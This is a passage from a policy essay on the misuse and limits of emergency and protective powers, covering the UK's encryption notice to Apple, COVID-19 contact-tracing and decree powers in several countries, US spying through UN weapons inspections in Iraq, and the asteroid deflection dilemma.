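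Secrecy made all this hard to examine. A company that receives a notice may not reveal it, and IPCO's published table of approvals has no line for capability notices. When Apple went to the tribunal in early 2025, the Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. Campaign groups argued for openness, and on 7 April the tribunal refused the Home Office's request. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes how the organisation, Liberty and two individuals then pursued their own case against the notices. The tribunal planned to hear both cases on "assumed facts", so that lawyers could argue in public about what the law would allow if the reports were true.

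Before it could do so, the facts seem to have changed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported a new order, issued in September and aimed at British users. That same month the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought another claim in July 2026.

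The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) heard the dispute over secrecy in September. It held part of the hearing in public, part without the campaign groups, and part without either the groups or Apple. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the excluded parties, which rarely happens in the American surveillance court. Two members of the US Congress had written to ask for more openness. They said that the British government had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden the company to discuss the matter further with Congress.

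The Home Office argued that confirming or denying a notice would damage national security. This makes some sense, because if a government denied having issued a notice whenever there wasn't one, people could infer from its silence that there was. Criminals could then avoid the services that the police can read. But by 2026 criminals could already have learned about the Apple notice from the news, and on 19 November the tribunal rejected the government's argument. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the Home Office must now confirm that it gave Apple a notice, although it can keep some details secret.

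The tribunal took the government's secrecy claims seriously but rejected them twice. In both cases, however, newspapers had already published the story. Without the leak, Apple could still have brought a secret challenge, but the campaign groups would not have known there was anything to contest. The 2024 amendments help a little because notices must now be renewed every two years, which brings old ones back to a commissioner.

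The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and until then Apple's British customers remain without Advanced Data Protection.

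## COVID-19 emergency powers and contact-tracing data

In early 2020, COVID-19 gave governments a strong reason to take powers that most of their citizens would have refused them a year earlier. They closed schools and borders, confined people to their homes, and recorded who had met whom. Enough time has passed to check which of these powers governments gave up, which they used for other purposes, and who made them stop.

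### How an emergency begins and ends

An *emergency power* lets a government depart from ordinary law during a crisis. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *Emergencies* (2022) that nine out of ten constitutions provide for such powers. Typically the government or parliament declares an emergency, which allows ministers, for example, to rule by decree for a limited time. The emergency then lapses unless it is renewed.

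The Roman Republic had an early version of emergency powers. According to *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (Kemp, 2021), the Senate appointed dictators 95 times over 300 years, each to deal with a specific problem such as an approaching army. A dictator had complete control of the military, but only for six months, and the Senate kept control of the budget. Few dictators abused the post until the Republic's decline.

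Modern emergencies are often easier to renew. In February 2020 the United States had 32 national emergencies in force, the oldest about 40 years old, and presidents of both parties had renewed them. That year 124 countries declared a state of emergency because of COVID-19.

Some European governments imposed lockdowns without formally suspending any rights, although Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows such suspensions in an emergency. Greene (2020), in *Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights*, argued that they should have used Article 15, because a formal suspension marks a lockdown as exceptional. If a government claims that confining everyone at home is compatible with ordinary human rights law, and judges agree, people may have weaker rights after the emergency too.

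### Singapore's promise of health use only

In 2020, Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system that people could use through a phone app or a small token they carried. It used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby for some time, but not where they had been. The device encrypted these records and deleted them after 25 days. If a user caught COVID-19, health officials could use the records to find people they might have infected.

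On 4 and 5 June 2020, two ministers told Singapore's Parliament that officials would use data from the TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. But Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to hand over data for a criminal investigation, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. Mothership's *TraceTogether timeline* (2021) reports that in late October a member of the public asked one of the ministers, Vivian Balakrishnan, whether he was sure the code didn't apply. His staff checked and found that it did. They also found that the police had already requested the data once, after a murder in May 2020, and had got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

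The public learned only on 4 January 2021 that the police could obtain TraceTogether data, when a junior minister confirmed it in reply to an MP's question (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question*). By then 78% of residents were taking part in the contact-tracing programme. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) said of the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." That may well be true, but he had known about the problem for more than two months while people kept joining. In a speech to Parliament, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition MP Lim (2021) blamed the uproar on the blanket assurances ministers had given since mid-2020.

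In February 2021 Parliament passed an urgent law that limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, which South China Morning Post's *Singapore limits police use of TraceTogether contact-tracing data* lists as terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, weapons, drugs and escapes from custody. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law gave the police less access than the code had, but more than the ministers had promised. The police did not use the data between February and August 2021, according to the home affairs minister's answer to an MP (Shanmugam, 2021, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question*).

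Singapore's law required officials to delete contact-tracing data once the system was no longer needed, but it let a minister decide when that was. In early 2023 the government stopped requiring infected people to submit their records, though it kept the system and users' registration details in case a more dangerous variant appeared (Gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic* (2023)). A year later it dismantled the system. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced in *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) that by 1 February 2024 officials had deleted all the contact-tracing data except records from a murder case of May 2020. The police will keep those records indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

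Western Australia had a similar problem with the codes people scanned when entering public places. Its premier had promised that only contact tracers would see the data. After a gunman killed a biker gang leader at a Perth speedway in December 2020, the police obtained the check-in records of 2,439 people who had attended. *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, an Associated Press investigation (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022), reports that detectives solved the case by other means, including footprints, phone tracking and a confession. In both places, politicians made promises about the data without first changing the law that let the police demand it.

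### Israel's use of its security service

Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, could trace infections without an app because it already held the necessary data. Phone companies had been sending it metadata on the country's communications, including phone locations, for nearly two decades. Israelis learned of this database, known as the Tool, from a newspaper after Shin Bet had begun using it to trace infections, as Cahane recounts in *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (2021).

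When someone tested positive, the health ministry sent Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. Shin Bet worked out where the patient had been over the previous 14 days and who had been nearby for more than 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those people to tell them to stay at home. The tracking did not require anyone's consent and worked on any mobile phone.

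The tracking began around 8 March 2020 without a legal basis, as Israel's state comptroller later determined. About a week later the government issued emergency regulations to authorise it. On 19 March the Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop within days unless the newly elected parliament, the Knesset, set up committees to oversee it. The Knesset did so, and the government then relied on a clause in the Shin Bet law about "essential national security interests". A Knesset subcommittee agreed to let the tracking continue until 30 April.

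In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (26 April 2020), Israel's Supreme Court ruled that Shin Bet's contact tracing had been lawful but needed legislation to continue. The judges allowed the government to use the security service outside its usual work only against a severe and imminent danger, when there was no time to develop a better alternative. The outbreak had met this test in March, but urgency became a weaker justification the longer the Knesset had to pass a law. The court also required Shin Bet to get journalists' consent before tracing them, because tracing could reveal their sources.

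Health officials had told the subcommittee that they could not say when they would stop needing the tracking, and that they would need it even more once the lockdown eased. This was a reasonable view of how to contain an epidemic, but it meant that an improvement in the epidemic would not by itself have ended the surveillance. The court was therefore right to want someone other than the health ministry to set the limit.

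In July 2020 the Knesset passed a temporary law that allowed Shin Bet to track people only when there were more than 200 new cases a day. Each authorisation lasted at most 21 days and needed a Knesset committee's approval. On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court left the law in place by six votes to one but told the government to write narrower criteria. Israel's mission in Geneva says in *The legality of using surveillance technology* that, until the government did so, Shin Bet could track only patients who refused to cooperate with human contact tracers. Justice Isaac Amit wrote that Israel was the only Western democracy to have enlisted its secret service against the virus (Michigan Public (2021)).

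Phone tracking alone accounted for 7% of the cases that Israel had detected by December 2020, and interviews accounted for the rest (Lincoln Daily News, 2021). That share matters because each person who stays at home may spare several others from infection. But it doesn't measure how many infections the tracking prevented, or how many people it wrongly sent home. Cahane notes that the Tool's location data could be too inaccurate for contact tracing.

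The law expired in July 2021. When the Omicron variant appeared that November, the government issued new five-day emergency regulations while it drafted another law. The Supreme Court upheld them, relying partly on classified evidence that the challengers could not see. Later that day, the government announced that it would not extend them. It cited professional reasons, but Cahane thinks opposition from Knesset members of several parties deterred it.

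During unrest in Jerusalem in May 2021, Shin Bet used the same technology to text people it suspected of violence at the Al-Aqsa Mosque, telling them, "We will hold you accountable." Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds of Arabs received the message, including some who merely lived or worked nearby. Shin Bet had built the Tool for security work long before the pandemic, and contact tracing was the new use, so Burke and colleagues are only partly right to describe the texts as a use of coronavirus technology for an unrelated purpose. The temporary law and its expiry limited the contact tracing but not what Shin Bet could do with the Tool as a security service.

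### Hungary's six years of rule by decree

Hungary's government first declared a "state of danger", a special legal regime that lets ministers suspend or depart from laws by decree, on 11 March 2020. The state of danger had only one break in its first five years, from June to November 2020, according to *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026), a study of the emergency legislation. In May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government changed the justification for it from the pandemic to the war.

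Parliament had to renew the emergency every six months, but Orbán's coalition dominated it. Legislators approved the last extension in October 2025 by 127 votes to 56, which kept the emergency in force through the election of April 2026 (Telex, *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May*, 2025). An expiry date is a weak check when the governing party controls the renewal vote.

Orbán's government issued more than 170 decrees in four years on the grounds of the war, according to XpatLoop's *War-Related State of Emergency Lifted in Hungary* (2026). Many had little to do with the war. On 3 February 2026, for example, the government ended pending lawsuits over a "solidarity contribution" that it made local authorities pay to the state. One of the plaintiffs was the city of Budapest. The decree also stopped the local authorities from seeking any other remedy in court, according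 to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026).

Orbán governed with emergency powers for years, but they did not make his government impossible to remove, and he lost the election on 12 April. Ending the emergency was still awkward because some 150 to 160 decrees were due to lapse on the same day, and the government had never published some of them, according to *Koniec po siedmiu latach* on the Polish news site Interia. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, at first asked for an extension to the end of May to allow time to change the law. Instead, the new parliament passed an act on 9 May that turned the most important decrees into ordinary statutes.

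On 14 May Magyar announced the end of rule by decree and a return to "normality" (Euronews). Some of the rules made by decree remain, including simplified administrative procedures and measures to secure energy supplies (DLA Piper, *Regulatory Updates from Hungary*, 2026). Parliament can now amend these like any other law, which is an improvement. But even a government that had campaigned against Orbán couldn't simply discard everything he had done by decree.

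Magyar has also kept a separate state of emergency over migration, which began years before the pandemic. In September he extended it until 31 December 2026, arguing that even a small legal change could weaken Europe's external border (XpatLoop's *Migration State of Emergency in Hungary Extended until Year End* (2026)).

### How Apple and Google withheld the contact list

A clear political abuse of pandemic technology happened in China, where people needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter many buildings. In June 2022, customers of a bank that had frozen their money planned a protest in Zhengzhou. Xu Zhihao, who had tested negative, scanned his code at the city's station and saw it turn red. Police took him to a basement to quarantine. A government inquiry later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 people, many of whom had planned to protest. They could do this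 because the authorities controlled everyone's code from a central system.

Apple and Google designed their system for contact-tracing apps so that no central authority would have such control. Suppose Maria's brother has one of these apps and sits next to a stranger on a tram. His phone broadcasts a random-looking code by Bluetooth, changing it every few minutes, and the stranger's phone stores the codes it receives. A few days later he tests positive. The health authority gives him a verification code that lets him upload the keys his phone used to generate its recent broadcasts. The stranger's phone regularly downloads all such keys and checks them against its stored codes. If one matches, and the two phones were close enough for long enough, the stranger's phone displays a warning.

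In a decentralized contact-tracing system, the central server receives the keys of infected people but no list of whom they met. Police who obtained everything on the server still couldn't tell who had met whom. If they seized someone's phone, they would find codes from other phones, which would reveal little without the keys of those phones' owners. The system is a simple example of *structured transparency*, an arrangement that reveals only one agreed fact.

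TraceTogether, like the Apple and Google design, stored its records on people's phones. The difference was that Singapore's government could decrypt TraceTogether's records and link them to registered phone numbers. An official who changed his mind about police access needed only a legal power, which he already had. Under the Apple and Google design, he would have had to persuade people to install a different app.

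The tradeoff was that public health officials could not see where an outbreak was growing, phone the people at risk or find out whether those people had stayed at home. They also had trouble learning whether the apps worked. By June 2021, 26 of 56 US states and territories (including the District of Columbia) had launched an app, all of them on this system. GAO's *Exposure Notification* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found only limited data on how well the apps worked. States were also slow to issue verification codes, and the phones sometimes misjudged distance.

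A centralized contact-tracing system was not necessarily more useful. Australia's national app, COVIDSafe, identified only two infected people whom contact tracers would not have found anyway. Australian intelligence agencies incidentally collected some of the app's data, but the country's intelligence inspector found no evidence that anyone had decrypted or used it. A new government scrapped the app in August 2022 as a waste of money.

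Even with this design, GAO thought people might doubt that the apps protected their privacy, partly because there were few independent assessments and no federal law to protect the data. The protection came from two companies rather than a legislature, and voters could not have stopped them from designing the system differently.

### What comparisons between countries can show

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, even after they controlled for the severity of the disaster. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths. They considered several explanations and thought the most plausible was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

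This is good evidence that generous emergency powers don't reliably save lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths. Countries don't receive their constitutions at random. A country with a history of weak government may give its leaders sweeping powers and also build poor flood defences, in which case the constitution didn't cause the deaths. The finding on rights has one advantage, since governments don't choose when earthquakes strike. But countries where it is easy to declare an emergency may differ in other ways that also put rights at risk. Pandemics also differ from earthquakes because controlling them may require months of restrictions.

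The figures on abuses during the pandemic are mostly counts of the countries that took a given measure. Kemp, drawing on two public trackers, reports that 32 countries used the military or military orders to enforce rules, 22 used surveillance drones, 28 censored the internet and 13 shut it down. The campaign group Freedom House found that at least 30 governments used the pandemic to expand mass surveillance, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. These counts show that such measures were common, but not how many of them lasted or what the same governments would have done without a pandemic. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, noted that governments that already suppressed the media tended to use the virus to censor more, which suggests that the crisis often gave them an opportunity they had wanted.

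Kemp also cites a review in *Nature Human Behaviour* that ranked 20 kinds of pandemic measure by effectiveness. Surveillance, police and army interventions, and activating an emergency response all ranked in the bottom seven. This is evidence against the more forceful measures, though governments introduced many measures at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Activating an emergency response may also have been more useful than its rank suggests, because the declaration may have been the legal basis for measures that did work, such as a ban on large gatherings.

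### The stomp reflex and the ratchet

Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governments respond to disasters with a "stomp reflex", giving more power to the people at the top and restricting everyone else. Leaders often justify this by citing the fear that the public will panic, but disaster researchers have found that mass panic is rare and that people usually help one another. Kemp believes leaders are more likely to panic than the public, and that technology companies and intelligence agencies benefit from the surveillance that follows. He also argues that control can make a disaster worse. The world lost days or weeks in which it could have responded to the virus because China suppressed early information about it.

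Kemp's favourite counterexample is Taiwan, where a health official noticed a popular post about the virus on a discussion board and the government acted early. Volunteer programmers later built apps that showed which pharmacies had masks. Taiwan had recorded only ten deaths when Kemp wrote in April 2021. Because Taiwan is an island, which makes it easier to keep a virus out, one can't tell how much of its success was due to openness.

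The stomp reflex describes Orbán's Hungary and China's health codes well, but not the Apple and Google system. The two companies used the crisis to build a system that gave governments less data than many had wanted.

The best-known version of the ratchet argument is in the economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. Higgs argued that the state expands in each war or depression and then shrinks, but not all the way back, partly because people get used to its new role and courts have approved it. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, put it more strongly, telling the Associated Press that once a state has such a power, it is very unlikely ever to go away.

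Scott-Railton's version was too pessimistic about several of these cases. Singapore deleted its contact-tracing data, Australia scrapped its app and Israel's law expired. Higgs's version has been more accurate. Israel's government had rehearsed restarting the phone tracking in a drill, and did restart it a few weeks later, within days of hearing about Omicron. The resulting court ruling may allow short revivals in future. In Hungary, rules that began as emergency decrees are now permanent law. But some of those rules may be sensible and parliament would have passed them anyway, and a rule isn't an abuse just because it began in a crisis and outlasted it.

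The best reply to both arguments is that some of these powers saved many lives. Kemp himself accepts that lockdowns saved millions of people, though he also cites a study in which nearly half of the fall in transmission came from people changing their behaviour before any lockdown. He objects to secrecy, surveillance and force, and would let a jury of citizens help decide on restrictions. If a government had refused all emergency powers for fear of the ratchet, more people would have died in 2020.

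### Stricter conditions for emergency powers

The law professors Chachko and Linos argue in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that governments should sometimes be able to use emergencies to make large changes, not just to restore what existed before. They want courts to allow this only if a measure has broad support across party lines, has an expiry date, is subject to court review, and does not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly. Of the three American examples they examine, President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry meets these conditions, but President Biden's cancellation of student debt and President Trump's border wall do not.

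Critics at Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian campaign group, call Chachko and Linos's requirement of consensus arbitrary and amorphous. A more serious problem is that consensus is easiest to reach when everyone is frightened. In October 2001 nearly every US senator voted for the Patriot Act, which the government later used to justify the phone-records programme. Chachko and Linos recognise this danger and rely on their other conditions to deal with it. One of these, a ban on discrimination, would have done little against a programme that covered everybody, though another, an expiry date, did eventually help.

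The requirement of cross-party support would have been more useful in Hungary, where a governing majority kept renewing its own powers. But Chachko and Linos intend their test for stable democracies with strong courts. A judge can't apply it after the government has ended the lawsuit by decree, as Orbán's government did in Budapest's case.

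## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and the use of inspection for spying

International bodies can also hold powers to prevent catastrophe. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The inspectors could enter any building in the country without warning. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used their work as cover for spying on the Iraqi government and army. By then Iraq had stopped cooperating with the inspectors, and almost four years passed before others with similar powers could enter the country.

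### Why the inspectors depended on governments

The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 as part of the ceasefire. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, handled Iraq's nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. According to UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, Iraq agreed to give inspectors "unimpeded access" to any site. They could also copy records, interview people, take samples and install monitoring equipment. The Council would not lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports until Iraq had given up the weapons.

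The plan assumed that Iraq would declare its weapons and the inspectors would check the declarations, but Iraq lied about what it had. In March 1992 it admitted that it had secretly destroyed 92 missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions that it had never declared. UNSCOM later found that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria and which hospitals buy by the kilogram. Charles Duelfer, the American deputy chairman of UNSCOM, recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that Iraqi officials blamed uneducated clerks for the size of the order. Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme in July 1995. A month later the head of its weapons industry defected, and Iraq acknowledged that it had been running an organised effort to hide weapons and documents.

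The inspectors needed spy planes, laboratories and weapons experts to find what Iraq was hiding, and the UN had few of its own. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the body that replaced UNSCOM, explains that only a few governments could supply them. UNSCOM also had no regular budget in its early years, so it took what governments offered. In 1998 its head office had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them lent by governments. The United States flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq for UNSCOM free of charge. Duelfer thought UNSCOM had to borrow experts from national security agencies because nobody else employs people who know about ballistic missiles.

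Inspectors signed a contract promising not to take instructions from their governments or give them information without permission. When an interviewer asked Duelfer how much information inspectors had passed back to their own governments, he answered, "Frankly, a lot." Any inspectorate that borrows staff will have this problem, because the staff eventually return to their own countries.

### The radio scanners

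In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US marine, suggested that inspectors carry radio scanners. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved the idea in 1996. The inspectors recorded coded conversations among the forces that guarded President Saddam Hussein, because the same forces were hiding the weapons. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. Some were warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming. The decoding took too long to help during the inspections themselves, but UNSCOM learned from the decoded messages how Iraq hid things.

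In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It installed automatic equipment that sent the intercepted conversations to the NSA, and it decided what to pass on to UNSCOM. US officials confirmed this to the Washington Post in January 1999 (article reposted by Klevnas in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*). They said that Washington had shared everything relevant to the inspectors' work, and that the other material it kept, some of which might help it destabilise Saddam's government, was a bonus.

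In the Washington Post of 6 January, Gellman (1999) quoted a memo from before the takeover, which Ekeus gave the director of the CIA in September 1996. Ekeus complained that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" that year and that US agencies had not let it see the data.

The participants disagreed about much of the rest. Ritter, who resigned in August 1998, said that the Americans had "bullied their way in" and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing since (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). US officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had given secrets to Israel. They said they had taken over the operation because inspectors who carried scanners were in danger. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, denied handing the Americans any such operation.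 "We have never conducted spying for anybody," he said (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

Butler's denial is hard to reconcile with the officials' account that he was one of two people at UNSCOM who received the intercepts. He may have regarded the listening as help with disarmament rather than spying. Neither he nor Ritter could know everything the NSA kept. Some UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material. They were in much the same position as the surveillance court in 2009, which had to rely on the NSA's description of its own work.

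It is also unclear how far Washington wanted the intercepts for use against Saddam. Advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence that it wanted them for this. But on the day Gellman's article appeared, Annan's spokesman said that Annan had no evidence that UNSCOM had assisted US intelligence. The State Department denied that the United States had worked with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government, but this did not rule out that the information was useful for that purpose.

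Duelfer defended the scanners, arguing that listening to Iraqi convoys was no different in principle from photographing them from a U-2. This is a good argument as long as the inspectors control the recordings. A bodyguard might mention a hidden missile and where the president was sleeping in the same conversation, so the inspectors could not record one without the other. As with incidental collection, much depends on what happens to the extra material. Ritter said his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety, but UNSCOM could not insist on this once the NSA controlled the recordings.

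### The antennas in the camera relays

In a second, more damaging report, published on 2 March 1999, Gellman (1999) described an operation that, according to his sources, the United States had hidden from UNSCOM's chairmen.

UNSCOM monitored weapons plants and laboratories across Iraq with video cameras, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras began to send pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman's sources said that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden extra antennas inside. These picked up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Such links have narrow beams that are hard to intercept from aircraft and satellites, so a relay on a nearby hilltop was very useful.

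Most of these messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in "the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps. The sources said the CIA told Duelfer about the antennas so that UNSCOM's head office would not interfere, but did not tell Ekeus or Butler. One US official said Washington had not wanted to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi communications.

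The evidence for this operation is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officials and from documents that Gellman described but did not publish. Ekeus didn't believe the report, saying that Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. US spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny it, but they declined to repeat an earlier denial that the United States had placed agents on UN teams. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

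If the report is accurate, the relays were a much clearer abuse than the scanners. The scanners collected information that the inspectors needed, whereas the antennas had no use for disarmament, and Iraq had agreed to the relays only for carrying pictures. Gellman's sources said that US officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspection and thought discovery unlikely. But they also said that by May 1997 an Iranian agent had already guessed that Americans were intercepting signals from the UN's offices in Baghdad.

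### How the commission ended

Iraq expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 and stopped all cooperation on 31 October 1998. Butler withdrew his staff on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The detailed newspaper reports of eavesdropping appeared about three weeks later, so they did not cause the inspectors to leave Iraq.

Iraq's suspicions of spying contributed to the breakdown, according to UNMOVIC's history. But Iraq also resented inspections of its security services and had a long record of concealment. Duelfer thought Iraq had concluded by August 1998 that the United States would never let the oil embargo end, however well Iraq behaved. No one can say how much longer Iraq would have cooperated if nobody had spied on it.

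The reports of spying hurt UNSCOM most in the Security Council. UNSCOM had no troops, so its power to enter a building depended on the Council's willingness to punish Iraq for refusing. Russia, France and China already wanted a softer approach, and the reports gave them a good reason to oppose the inspectors' return. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) found that some officials also feared for other UN disarmament work. Butler left when his term ended in June 1999, and nobody succeeded him. The Council replaced UNSCOM that December.

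Another reason for distrust, Lynch pointed out, was that the bombs of December 1998 had hit security organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating, and the home of the man in charge of both hiding the weapons and protecting Saddam. Lynch could not establish whether the intercepts had helped to choose the targets. A government in Iraq's position would probably assume that they had, and that future inspectors would help to plan further attacks.

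James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, argued that UNSCOM set no precedent because other countries accept arms inspection voluntarily. But their freedom to refuse makes UNSCOM's example more harmful. If inspectors may be working for a hostile army, even a country with no banned weapons has a reason to keep them out, and a country that does have them can credibly give the same reason.

### What inspection achieved

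Despite all this, UNSCOM destroyed a great many weapons. By March 1998, according to UNSCOM (1998), it had supervised the destruction of:

- 48 operational long-range missiles
- 38,537 chemical munitions, some of them empty
- 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agent
- more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make such agents
- Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant

A dedicated team destroyed the chemical weapons between 1992 and 1994, before anyone carried a scanner, so this success owed nothing to the eavesdropping.

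Inspection also seems to have deterred Iraq from resuming banned weapons work. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that Iraq dropped some hidden missile projects once regular monitoring began, and worked on banned missiles again between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were there. UNMOVIC was judging a system it had helped to run, but senior Iraqis also said in interviews that the inspections had deterred them. After the invasion of 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

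UNSCOM never proved that Iraq was disarmed. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq could not account for thousands of chemical warheads that it said it had used, lost or destroyed. After the inspectors left, foreign governments had to guess what weapons remained, and the American and British governments went to war partly on the basis of a mistaken guess.

The United States gained comparatively little from the spying. Its officials said the intercepts they kept from the scanner operation were of little value against Saddam, but Gellman's sources thought the army messages from the relays were considerably more useful to military planners.

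### The safeguards in UNMOVIC

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its rules dealt with most of the ways governments had been able to use UNSCOM.

Almost all of UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, including those on short contracts, and the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. A UN panel had recommended this arrangement in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, which matters as much as who employs the inspectors, because a rigged relay can be used for spying even if every inspector is loyal. The same would be true of devices for monitoring AI chips.

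Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, but only through Blix or one small office, and only about banned weapons. UNMOVIC could tell them what kind of information it needed and ask them to clarify a tip, but it gave them no intelligence in return. UNMOVIC staff saw sensitive information only if their work required it.

The Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that these new limits on sharing intelligence and recruiting inspectors might hinder the inspectors' work. A government that gets nothing in return has less reason to help, and there were later allegations that governments had withheld useful intelligence. Blix needed intelligence from governments. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, he told the Security Council that it had led his inspectors to documents in one case.

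A UN contract does not guarantee loyalty either. Duelfer was certain that Iraq had paid at least one person on the UN payroll for information about UNSCOM. He thought staff lent by governments were easier to discipline, because he could phone their government and have them home in two days, while the UN found it very hard to dismiss anyone. But this works only if the government disapproves of what its expert has done, not if it ordered the operation itself.

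UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out more than 750 inspections before the war began in March 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. Iraq admitted the inspectors under the threat of invasion, so their return does not show that Iraq trusted the new rules. UNMOVIC thought its inspectors' mix of nationalities helped, because Iraq could not plausibly accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

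### The rules for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has had similar rules for much longer. Its statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments or to disclose confidential information they learn at work. Its standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons also forbids the agency to pass what it learns from inspections to any other state. A country may also object to particular inspectors. It would have been dangerous to give Iraq that right in 1991, when it was trying to obstruct every inspection.

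The agency's rules also allow its staff to see the information only if they need it for their inspection work. The agency may give specific findings to its Board of Governors, to the extent necessary to carry out the agreement. The board needs to know about a suspected violation to act on it, but its members are governments, many of which have their own intelligence services.

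## Asteroid deflection: a defence that could be used as a weapon

Someone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. That would be the misuse of a capability, whereas in Iraq the United States misused a power to prevent catastrophe by taking information the inspectors didn't need. An asteroid defence doesn't carry that risk, because telescopes that search for asteroids don't collect information about people.

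This problem is known as the *deflection dilemma*. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces the idea to Dandridge Cole, an American writer on space in the early 1960s. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the asteroid researcher Steven Ostro gave the best-known version of the argument in the summer of 1994, shortly before a comet hit Jupiter.

### Sagan and Ostro's argument

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would be large enough to cause a global catastrophe, ruining agriculture and probably killing more than a billion people. They expected such an impact about once every 500,000 years, or a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000 in the 21st century. Averaged over time, that comes to about 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million a year from tobacco at the time.

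In 1994, the most widely discussed way to deflect an asteroid was to set off nuclear explosions near its surface. A single large blast might break the asteroid apart, so engineers would "herd" it with several smaller ones and check its orbit after each. Sagan and Ostro pointed out that the same method could steer a harmless asteroid into Earth. They thought this would be harder than deflection, but not by orders of magnitude. One of the best candidates they knew of was the asteroid 1991 OA. In 2070, explosions totalling about 60 megatons, only slightly more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, could put it on a collision course.

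Astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide, and perhaps only one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it. But Sagan and Ostro thought there were about 2,000 asteroids of this size, and that with a nearly complete catalogue an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it into Earth. The survey needed to warn people of dangerous asteroids would therefore also help an attacker choose one.

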